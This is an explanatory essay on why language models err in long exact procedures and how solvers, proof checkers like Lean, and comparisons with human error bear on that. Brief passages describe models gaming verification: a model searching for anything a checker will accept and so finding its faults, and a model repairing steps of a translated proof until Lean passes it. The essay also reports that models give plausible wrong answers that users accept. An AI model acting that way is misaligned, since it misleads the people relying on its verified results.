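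In the main experiment, ordinary programs did the arithmetic. The model had to call the right program, copy the result, put the four numbers in their new order and pass them to the next call, 196 times in all. If it got each call right 99% of the time, it would finish correctly in 14% of attempts.

The model produced the correct fingerprint in 21 of the 34 runs that gave one, or 62%. This overstates the success rate because it leaves out sessions in which the model got stuck in a loop or stopped early. Pai and Xian logged 105 sessions with this provider, and 71 produced no fingerprint. Counting those as failures gives 21 out of 105, or 20%. But the 71 also include runs that the researchers aborted during development, so 20% understates the success rate. If errors were independent, a 62% success rate would correspond to about one error in 400 calls, and a 20% rate to about one in 120.

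The results also depended on which company ran the model. When another company ran it, the same model produced only two fingerprints, both wrong, and 71 sessions produced none.

Pai and Xian attribute much of the trouble to the model losing access to its earlier reasoning. Some services delete each chain of thought before the next call. When this happened, the model usually lost track of the procedure within the first 12 to 24 calls. Moving the same text into the model's visible reply did not help, so having the information in the prompt wasn't enough. Training may have made the model depend on finding its reasoning in a particular place.

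In the running-sum experiment, Qwen3 models did well even though the software deleted their reasoning after each turn, probably because each turn told them which word to add next. In the MD5 task, by contrast, the model had to remember where it was in the procedure and decide what to call. MAKER's calls need no history because its program supplies both the position and the previous move.

In a harder version, Pai and Xian replaced the arithmetic programs with further copies of gpt-oss-120b. Three copies did each calculation, and the majority answer was used. The copies typically erred by subtracting the wrong multiple of 2³² when a sum grew too large, and voting removed most of these errors. The pair of models computed complete fingerprints this way, but Pai and Xian give no separate success count for this version.

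Most failures came from the model in charge, which had no other copies to outvote it. It most often put the four numbers in the wrong order, or skipped or repeated a call. Some of these errors followed a pattern. In seven long runs, the model jumped from round 39 to round 48, leaving out the second half of a block of 16 similar rounds, and none of those runs gave the right fingerprint. If several copies of the model tended to skip the same rounds, a vote among them could easily approve the mistake. A program that counted the rounds would prevent these skips.

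## What changes when a program does or checks the exact part?

In the MD5 experiment, programs did the arithmetic, but the model still had to call them 196 times in the right order, and it often lost track of which step it was on. A model doesn't have to track the steps if it writes one program for the whole procedure and lets a computer run it. In mathematics, a model can write a formal proof and submit it to a proof checker such as Lean, which should reject the proof if it is faulty. Running a program doesn't provide the same check, because a computer will also run a faulty program.

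### Writing the program instead of doing the steps

In 2023, Gao and colleagues' "program-aided" language models wrote their working as short Python programs, which a computer ran to get the answers. To find how many pencils are in 347 boxes of 28, the model only has to write 347 * 28.

Having the model write a program helps more as the procedure gets longer, because a short program can describe a very long calculation. Suppose a model makes an error in one out of every 1,000 lines or steps it writes. It will write a ten-line program correctly about 99% of the time. That program could repeat its lines to carry out 10,000 steps, but a model writing out the same steps itself would get them all right only about once in 22,000 attempts.

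The computer can't correct a model's misunderstanding of the question, though. If the model's program wrongly subtracts Oliver's five small kiwis, the computer will return 185 every time.

### Swapping neighbours, with and without a solver

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, measured how much a program helps. In its main task, a model gets a row of 8, 12 or 16 items and a target order, and must list swaps between neighbours that produce the target. For example, two swaps turn 3 1 2 into 1 3 2 and then 1 2 3. The researchers graded difficulty by the fewest swaps needed, from 1 to 60, but accepted any list that reached the target.

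Twelve models tried the puzzles with written reasoning alone, and then with a solver that returned a complete solution. On puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps, they solved 17–42% with written reasoning and 76–94% with the solver. Without the solver, accuracy fell to 50% at 19 swaps for the weakest model, Qwen-2.5-7B, and at 31 for the strongest, o3-mini. These are GPT-4o's percentages of correct answers:

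| Fewest swaps needed | Written reasoning | With the solver |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 87.5 | 94.2 |
| 11–20 | 64.5 | 93.8 |
| 21–30 | 43.0 | 92.1 |
| 31–40 | 25.8 | 89.4 |
| 41–50 | 13.9 | 86.7 |
| Over 50 | 6.6 | 82.3 |

The solver did the whole puzzle, so the model only had to call it and report the result. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the gap an upper limit on what tools can add. A model that had to write its own solver could also get the program wrong. Even with the solver, the models failed on 6–24% of the longer puzzles, which the researchers attribute to errors in formatting, parsing and copying. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94% to 82% as the puzzles grew, perhaps because it had more to copy.

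### Errors that grow along the way

If GPT-4o made an error on 2% of steps throughout, it would reach the 50% point at about 35 steps. It got there at 22. To explain the difference, Guo and colleagues use an error rate that rises as the chain of thought gets longer. For GPT-4o, their estimate of the error rate at step *d* is

0.02 + 0.001*d*,

or about 2% at the start and 5% at step 30. Adding up these rates gives an approximate chance of completing *d* steps without an error:

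exp(−0.02*d* − 0.0005*d*²).

The formula gives a success rate of 35% at 30 steps, where GPT-4o solved 34% of the puzzles. A constant 2% error rate per step would have given 55%. The formula also implies that GPT-4o could complete only about two steps with 95% reliability.

The paper presents the 0.001 as the ratio of an "attention decay rate" of 0.15 to an effective length of 150 steps. The data determine only the ratio. The researchers assumed the two separate values, so the 150 steps is not a measurement of how long attention keeps a clear record.

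There is better evidence that the error rate rises. A rising rate fits GPT-4o's results much more closely than a constant one. Errors also made further errors more likely, as in the running-sum experiment. A step was wrong 8.9% of the time after a wrong step, and 3.1% of the time after a correct one. But the puzzles that needed more swaps also had longer rows, so some of the rise could come from tracking 16 items instead of 8. Guo and colleagues partly answer this objection with two other tasks, in which the amount to track stayed fixed while the number of steps grew. The 50% points there were similar.

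### Is the limit architectural?

Guo and colleagues argue that these failures come from a limit of the transformer's architecture. In their account, a longer chain of thought spreads attention over more tokens, so the model reads the current state less precisely.

The paper's main test was to train Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, on 5,000 shortest solutions with every intermediate row written out. Its accuracy on puzzles needing more than 20 swaps rose only from 18.4% to 19.3%. As the paper acknowledges, this is little evidence about larger models or training on more examples.

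The paper's theory doesn't predict a limit near 30 steps either. By its formula, one layer with as many attention heads as GPT-3 could read about 18,425 bits about the state, and a row of 16 items takes only 44 bits. The researchers therefore explain the limit by the spreading of attention. But the spreading they measured accounts for only about 11% of the rise in errors, and they attribute the rest to a quantity they did not measure.

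The task also mixes finding a solution with keeping track of the row. It requires no search, although the prompt describes it as a search problem. Repeatedly swapping any two neighbours that are in the wrong order for the target always reaches the target in the fewest possible swaps. A model that doesn't use this method may make swaps that bring the row no closer to the target. The paper sorts 2,847 failed attempts by type of error, but these come from all eight of its tasks, including database queries and web navigation, so they don't show whether finding a solution or tracking the row caused more of the failures in the swapping puzzle. Putting the method in the prompt would have separated these two difficulties.

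Results on other tasks are strong evidence against a general ceiling of about 30 steps. GPT-5 added up lists of more than 2,000 numbers in writing, and GPT-6.1 Sol answered thousand-digit sums correctly 19 times out of 20. Percepta's transformer, which has an interpreter built into its parameters, runs for millions of steps. None of the twelve models in the ICML paper is newer than November 2025, and a limit of 8,192 visible tokens may have cut off some of the longest answers. The paper is good evidence that those models went wrong on this kind of puzzle, but it is weak evidence that transformers in general must do so.

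### How a checker makes a fallible author exact

A proof checker only has to recognise a valid proof, whereas a solver has to produce the answer. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that a formal proof spells out an argument down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The part of Lean that checks such a proof is called the kernel.

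With a checker, a model can be wrong nearly every time and still be useful. Suppose 1% of its attempts at a theorem are valid proofs. If the attempts are independent, 500 of them have a better than 99% chance of including a valid one, and the checker will find it. A vote can't do this, because it selects whatever the model writes most often. The checker can't guarantee that any attempt will be valid, and if none is, the system returns nothing.

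This depends on a very good checker, especially when valid attempts are rare. If a share *p* of attempts are valid, and the checker wrongly accepts a share *f* of the invalid ones, the chance that an accepted proof is valid is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

If *p* is 1% and a checker accepts 1% of invalid proofs, only about half of the proofs it accepts would be valid. If it accepts one invalid proof in a million, 99.99% of them would be.

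Until recently, the main obstacle was the labour of writing formal proofs. Hales reports that people spent about 20 working years on the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about where a certain function equals zero, which helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean instead of a conventional paper.

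Nobody could have trusted an argument of that length without a checker. If each line had just a one-in-a-million chance of containing an error, only about one such proof in 24 million would be free of them. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) The certification rests on four points:

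- Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Lean's kernel and several other checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

The checkers worked on an exported copy that contained no runnable code, so nothing hidden in the original files could interfere with them.

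Andrew Sutherland of MIT and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo also ran their own checks. Both used Claude Code to run them, but the checkers produced the verdicts. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that an independent checker called nanoda checked the entire exported proof in under half an hour. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) links to the scripts so that anyone can repeat the checks.

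On 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version with about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Its theorems are identical to the original's, and all six checkers that Rubinstein ran accepted it.

People can know that the proof is correct without understanding it. Rubinstein's draft guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on the Lean code for parts of the argument.

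### Is it the right theorem?

A checker verifies the statement it receives, which may differ from the one people have in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on interpreting such claims, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The statement is that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *n* is at least 3, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, though no valid proof of it can exist.

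A misstatement is more dangerous if it makes the theorem easier to prove. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately wrote one for the Goldbach conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. When Lean subtracts a larger natural number from a smaller one, the result is 0, so 3 + 3 − 20 = 0. Karazoupis used this subtraction in place of an exact equation, so the primes 3 and 3 satisfy the formal statement for every even number from 6 upwards. All six checkers correctly accepted the proof, because the formal statement is true. The experiment shows that more checkers can't catch a wrong statement, but it doesn't show how often models write one.

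Some theorems are hard to check because even their statements are hard to read. The Riemann hypothesis was an easier case because Mathlib already had a vetted version of the statement. The company Axiom had proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, but Xena estimates that a reader would need to check about 5,600 lines of definitions to confirm the statement. Xena also finds that, for around 38 of the 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code had passed could easily have assumed so.

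The translation of the argument can also go wrong. A model turning a written proof into Lean may repair or replace steps until the checker accepts the result. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that this happened with OpenAI's September proof about the equations of fluid flow, and that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. The Lean proof still establishes its formal theorem, but it doesn't show that the written argument is correct.

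### Can the checker be wrong?

Checkers can have bugs too. The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if we repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" that Lean accepted. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), the proof exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel, which Lean's developers fixed within an hour of receiving the bug report. A week-old version of nanoda had also accepted the proof, because of an unrelated bug.

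The two bugs make it harder to judge how much a second checker helps. De Moura, who created Lean, argues that independent checking still works, since getting an invalid proof past both programs took two separate faults. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, is sceptical, and knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel missed. The formula above also treats wrongly accepted proofs as accidents. If a model searches for anything the checker will accept, it may find a fault that random errors would almost never trigger.

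Lean's developers responded by having Claude write a new checker, con-leche, under heavy human supervision. Claude also wrote a proof that everything con-leche accepts is logically consistent, assuming that set theory is consistent, and the official kernel checked that proof. As de Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, this removes programming mistakes in the checker, but not faults in the software that compiles and runs it. Con-ron, a version of the checker written in another programming language, reduces that risk. Both checkers accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the July bug gives little reason to doubt that proof.

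### Work that no program can check

Most tasks have no equivalent of Lean. Williams suggests that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. A program could check whether a wedding plan stays within budget and seats every guest, but it couldn't check whether the guests will get along.

A developer can test a program on some inputs, but passing those tests doesn't prove that it works on others. A multiplication program that drops the carry between the third and fourth columns would pass every test with one-digit numbers. The developer could also write a formal specification and have a checker verify that the program meets it, but the specification might be wrong, just as a theorem might be misstated.

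### Whom does tool use vindicate?

Gary Marcus and Subbarao Kambhampati see the success of these systems as evidence that neural networks need symbolic parts. In 2024, Kambhampati and colleagues proposed LLM-Modulo, a framework in which a language model suggests plans and other programs check them. Guo and colleagues cite it to support their advice to leave long exact calculations to solvers.

Using a tool doesn't show that the user lacks the skill. People use paper and calculators, and nobody concludes that they can't reason. But this common comparison between models and people fits some models better than others. Someone who multiplies 347 by 28 on a calculator could usually do it on paper. A chain of thought serves the same purpose for a model as paper does for a person, and GPT-4o still failed most of the longer swapping puzzles with it. The leading models of October 2026 can multiply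 20-digit numbers in writing, so for them a calculator is closer to what it is for a person, a faster and safer way to do something they can already do.

Marcus and Kambhampati are right that the certainty of the Riemann proof comes from a symbolic program. But people rely on such programs too, as those who spent 20 working years on the Kepler proof did. In the Riemann proof, Lean only checked the argument that Alpöge and Claude had found. This division of labour is close to the one Kambhampati recommended, but further from the hybrid Marcus described in 2020, which would itself reason with explicit knowledge and models of the world.

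Kambhampati's practical advice has therefore held up well. But success with tools can't settle whether he is right that models mostly don't learn the algorithms behind procedures.

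## How do model errors and speed compare with people's?

Anyone who says that language models are slow and error-prone at easy tasks is comparing them with people, since a person's arithmetic is also worse than a calculator's. The comparison therefore depends on how well people do the same tasks, and people are less accurate at exact procedures than the word "easy" suggests.

### Are exact procedures easy for people?

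*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collected 315 simple-looking tasks, such as counting mugs in a picture, sorting a list or reversing a string of letters, that at least one model had got wrong. Four people tried each task with only pen and paper or a blank document. They got 80.3% of the answers right, typically in about a minute and a half. On a fifth of the tasks, at least two of the four people failed.

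The reviewer blamed faulty tasks for only 4 of the 248 wrong answers. When asked to list the capital letters in a sentence, for example, three of the four people left out a letter or added one.

People were least accurate on tasks that involved mathematics or following rules (76%) and most accurate on pictures (84%). The models showed the opposite pattern, with 98% on mathematics and rules and 83% on pictures. The models' scores cover only the tasks left after the researchers removed those that people found hard, so only the order of the categories is comparable. That order suggests that exact procedures are a poor example of something people do easily and models do badly.

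People working without paper are also limited by memory. To multiply 347 by 28 in their head, a person has to remember 2,776 (347 × 8) while working out 6,940 (347 × 20). *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) estimates that about half of people can repeat seven digits in order, but only 14% can repeat seven in reverse.

### How often do people slip?

Some of the best measurements of human error in long routine work come from medical research, where clerks copy data from paper forms into computers. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* combines results from 84 papers. Clerks who entered the data once got 0.29% of the fields wrong. The rate was 0.14% when the data were entered twice and compared, and 6.57% when people had to find the information in medical records first.

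Small error rates add up for people too. *Open access tools for quality-assured and efficient data entry* describes a tobacco survey in India in which 0.7% of the fields in individual records were wrong, but 24% of those records contained at least one error. With about 162 fields per record, about 68% of the records would have contained at least one error if errors had been independent and equally likely in every field.

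The gap arises because people's errors come in clusters. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* reports 23,099 errors at one site, all in the records of 659 of its 1,492 subjects. Those records averaged 35 errors each, perhaps because one slip, such as skipping a page, can cause errors in many fields. At another site, the 400 errors were spread over 311 records, close to what chance would produce. LeCun's formula assumes independent errors, so it would describe some groups of clerks well and others badly.

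Checking greatly reduces human error. At the West African sites, between 8% and 44% of subjects' records contained errors before the second entry, and none had a known error after staff corrected the differences. The true rate may not have been zero, because comparing the entries would not reveal a mistake that both clerks made.

Practice and training also seem to matter. In a vaccine trial in the Philippines, clerks' error rates took six to seven months to settle, according to *The data management of a phase III efficacy trial*. *Quality control of phenotypic forms data* describes a diabetes project that certified its data-entry staff and regularly checked samples of their work. The staff's overall error rate was 0.1%.

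By this standard, the best models make few errors in written arithmetic. GPT-6.1 Sol's results on thousand-digit sums imply roughly one error in 20,000 columns, while the certified staff made one in about 1,000 fields. The comparison is loose because a field can contain several characters and copying differs from adding.

### Better on hard questions, still unsafe on easy ones

A low average error rate is less reassuring if the errors occur where people don't expect them. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, testing 32 models, with GPT-4 among the newest. The questions covered addition, anagrams, geography, science and text editing, with 15 wordings for each kind. They estimated how hard people would find each question, and sorted the replies into those that were correct, those that were wrong and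 those that avoided the question.

Larger models, and models trained to follow instructions, gave more correct answers. But GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, with little gain on easy ones. In most of the tests, the models made some mistakes at every level of difficulty, even the easiest. GPT-4 came closest to avoiding mistakes in science, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

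Later models also avoided fewer questions. Early models often produced text that didn't answer the question, which made the failure obvious. GPT-4 almost always gave an answer, and many of its wrong answers looked plausible. People who judged the models' answers often accepted wrong ones, even on questions they considered easy. They judged reliably only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams.

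Accuracy had gone up, so "less reliable" in the paper's title means that users had more trouble predicting and spotting errors. Zhou and colleagues suggested that developers had caused part of the problem by penalising cautious answers in training. They did not test reasoning models or models with tools, so their study is evidence about an earlier generation of models.

### Easy questions in 2026

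Kelly and colleagues' benchmark shows how much of the problem remains. After removing ambiguous tasks and those that fewer than three of the four people solved, they kept 136 tasks, each in four closely related versions. Eighteen models tried every version six times without tools. The strictest measure is the chance that a model gets all of 16 attempts right, four on each version. These are some of the percentages:

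| Model | One attempt | All 16 attempts | All 16, mathematics and rules | All 16, pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 | 98.3 | 90.2 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 85.8 | 97.5 | 77.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 73.7 | 83.3 | 62.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 63.0 | 75.2 | 51.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8 | 25.6 | 30.0 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 18.6 | 46.5 | 4.1 |

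People got 90.8% right on the original version of these tasks, so the leading models did better than a typical person on a single attempt. The selection favoured tasks that people had solved and earlier models had failed, which made it harder for the models to outperform people.

No one gave people the 16-attempt test. A person who was right 90.8% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 16 attempts right only about 21% of the time. Real people would probably do better, because someone who can do a task once can usually do it again. Still, a score of 92.4% on this measure isn't obviously worse than what people would score.

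Smaller models still make errors even on simple procedures. Kelly and colleagues attributed 132 failures to slips in carrying out a text procedure, and 111 of these came from the smallest models. In 42 of the 132, the model worked out the correct result and then wrote a different final answer.

### Counting and rotating shapes

Models have a clearer disadvantage when they have to follow a procedure by eye. Budny, Ghods and colleagues (2025), in *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*, compared people with models that accept images. One task was to count between one and eight shapes. In another, people and models saw two letter-like shapes at different angles and had to decide whether they were the same or mirror images, so guessing would be right half the time. These are the percentages of correct answers:

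| Task | People | Models answering immediately | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count separate shapes, one colour | 98.7 | 85.0 | 95.6 |
| Count separate shapes, different colours | 98.5 | 91.3 | 99.7 |
| Count overlapping shapes, one colour | 69.9 | 43.9 | 43.9 |
| Count overlapping shapes, different colours | 71.8 | 61.7 | 72.1 |
| Compare rotated shapes | 79.6 | 56.7 | 58.1 |

Budny and colleagues think the models cannot examine an image one part at a time. A model can list "the red shape, the blue shape" in its chain of thought, but it cannot easily refer to one of several overlapping shapes of the same colour. This fits the results, since different colours helped the models much more than they helped people. The models also did worst on the tasks that took people longest.

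Tools removed some of the difficulty. On a harder set of rotations, OpenAI's o3 was right 88.8% of the time when it could rotate and crop the images, compared with 75.2% for people. But with eight overlapping shapes of one colour, it scored 10%, while people scored 73.5%. People also found the overlapping shapes hard, though the instructions asked them to be quick as well as accurate.

Newer models vary widely in how well they count. In *Give the Model a Finger*, Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026) measured how many dots a model could count before its accuracy fell below 80%. The limit was 3 dots for Grok 4.20, 20 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 150 for both Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But on photographs with 8 to 80 objects, the best model counted correctly only 52% of the time.

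In other tests from July 2026, the gap between people and models varied widely by task. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), which includes counting regions and connected shapes, three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5 scored 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. But on 90-degree mental rotations in *Spatial-IQ* (2026), people scored 46.4% and the best model scored 40.1%. GPT-6.2 Astra's results on Kelly and colleagues' pictures suggest that the gap has narrowed since then, although that benchmark uses different tasks.

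### How slow is a long multiplication?

Models are extremely slow compared with a processor, but not compared with a person using paper. The table gives rough figures for multiplying two 20-digit numbers:

| | Work | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor | 4 multiplications of 64-bit pieces, plus additions | under a millionth of a second | almost nothing |
| Reasoning model | up to 32,768 tokens | up to 5.5 minutes | up to 33 cents |
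| Person with paper | about 800 small steps | 40 minutes | $8 |

The token figure is the limit under which the leading models solved such problems in Mohsenvand's test. The model's time and cost are based on 100 tokens per second and $10 per million tokens. The person's are based on three seconds per step and pay of $12 an hour, about what Budny and colleagues paid their participants. A faster person or a more expensive model would change the figures, but probably not their order.

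Models often use fewer tokens than that limit. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), GPT-5 averaged 8,749 tokens per multiplication with maximal reasoning and 21 with minimal reasoning. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b averaged 1,820 with maximal reasoning. On one- and two-digit multiplications, it used 116 to 153 tokens, according to *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), which takes under two seconds at the assumed speed.

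Models can be slower than people on easy tasks if they reason for too long. Kelly and colleagues' final tasks took people about a minute, while Gemini 4 Hydrogen averaged 13,775 tokens on each, which would take more than two minutes at the same speed. At a lower setting, it used 601 tokens and did just as well. But cutting the reasoning can lower scores. At its low setting, Gemini 4 Carbon's score for all 16 attempts fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematics and rules, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on pictures.

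The amount of reasoning models do tracks human effort in some respects. MIT News reports that the kinds of problem that took people longest also took reasoning models the most tokens, and that arithmetic was the least demanding for both. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that this match did not depend on how much reasoning the models were allowed. Researchers disagree about whether the match means models and people solve the problems in similar ways.

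### Does accuracy fall more sharply for models?

Some people think a deeper difference is that a model's accuracy collapses once numbers reach a certain length, while a person's declines gradually.

The evidence supports the first half of this claim for models that answer without much written working. Balter and colleagues found that GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 91% when multiplying three-digit numbers to 18% when multiplying four-digit ones. The school method needs 9 one-digit products for the smaller problem and 16 for the larger, so if slips were independent and equally likely on each product, accuracy would have fallen only to about 85%.

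Models that write out their reasoning can multiply longer numbers before their accuracy drops. OpenAI's o1 began to struggle with factors of more than nine digits, according to AIhub's *Why ChatGPT struggles with math* (2024). By October 2026, the leading models showed no drop in accuracy with factors of up to 20 digits.

There is much less evidence about people, because none of these studies gave people and models the same multiplications at increasing lengths. Suppose a person with paper makes slips at the clerks' rate of 0.29% per step, and each multiplication takes one addition for every one-digit product. The person would get about 86% of five-digit multiplications right, 56% of ten-digit ones and 10% of 20-digit ones. This decline is gradual, but it follows from assuming a constant error rate. Budny and colleagues provide some direct support from a different task, in which people's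 accuracy fell much less steeply than the models' as the angle of rotation increased.

People working in their heads probably have a sharp limit too. Judging by the figures behind the estimate for repeating digits in reverse, about 82% of people can manage four digits but only 14% can manage seven. An individual's limit may be sharper still, because averaging over many people smooths out their separate limits. Comparing a model's immediate answers with a person's work on paper therefore exaggerates the difference.

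Users can fairly easily work around a sharp drop in accuracy at a known length by staying below it or using a calculator. Isolated failures on easy questions are harder to plan for. Among the 12 best models in Kelly and colleagues' test, most of the tasks with any failure had failures on only one of the four versions. How hard people found a task didn't help to predict these failures either, as models were slightly less accurate on tasks that all four people had solved (89%) than on those that three had solved (93%). That comparison covers only easy tasks, so it doesn't contradict Zhou and colleagues' finding that models do worse as questions get much harder for people.

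The errors can also be hard to notice. In 40% of the cases where a model gave a wrong answer to a prompt, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. A second clerk can catch such slips if the two clerks rarely make the same mistake, but different models often fail on the same prompt. In one spatial task, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version. That version had 78 wrong attempts out of 108, while the other three had 11 in total. A second model may therefore be least reliable on the questions where the first one needs checking.
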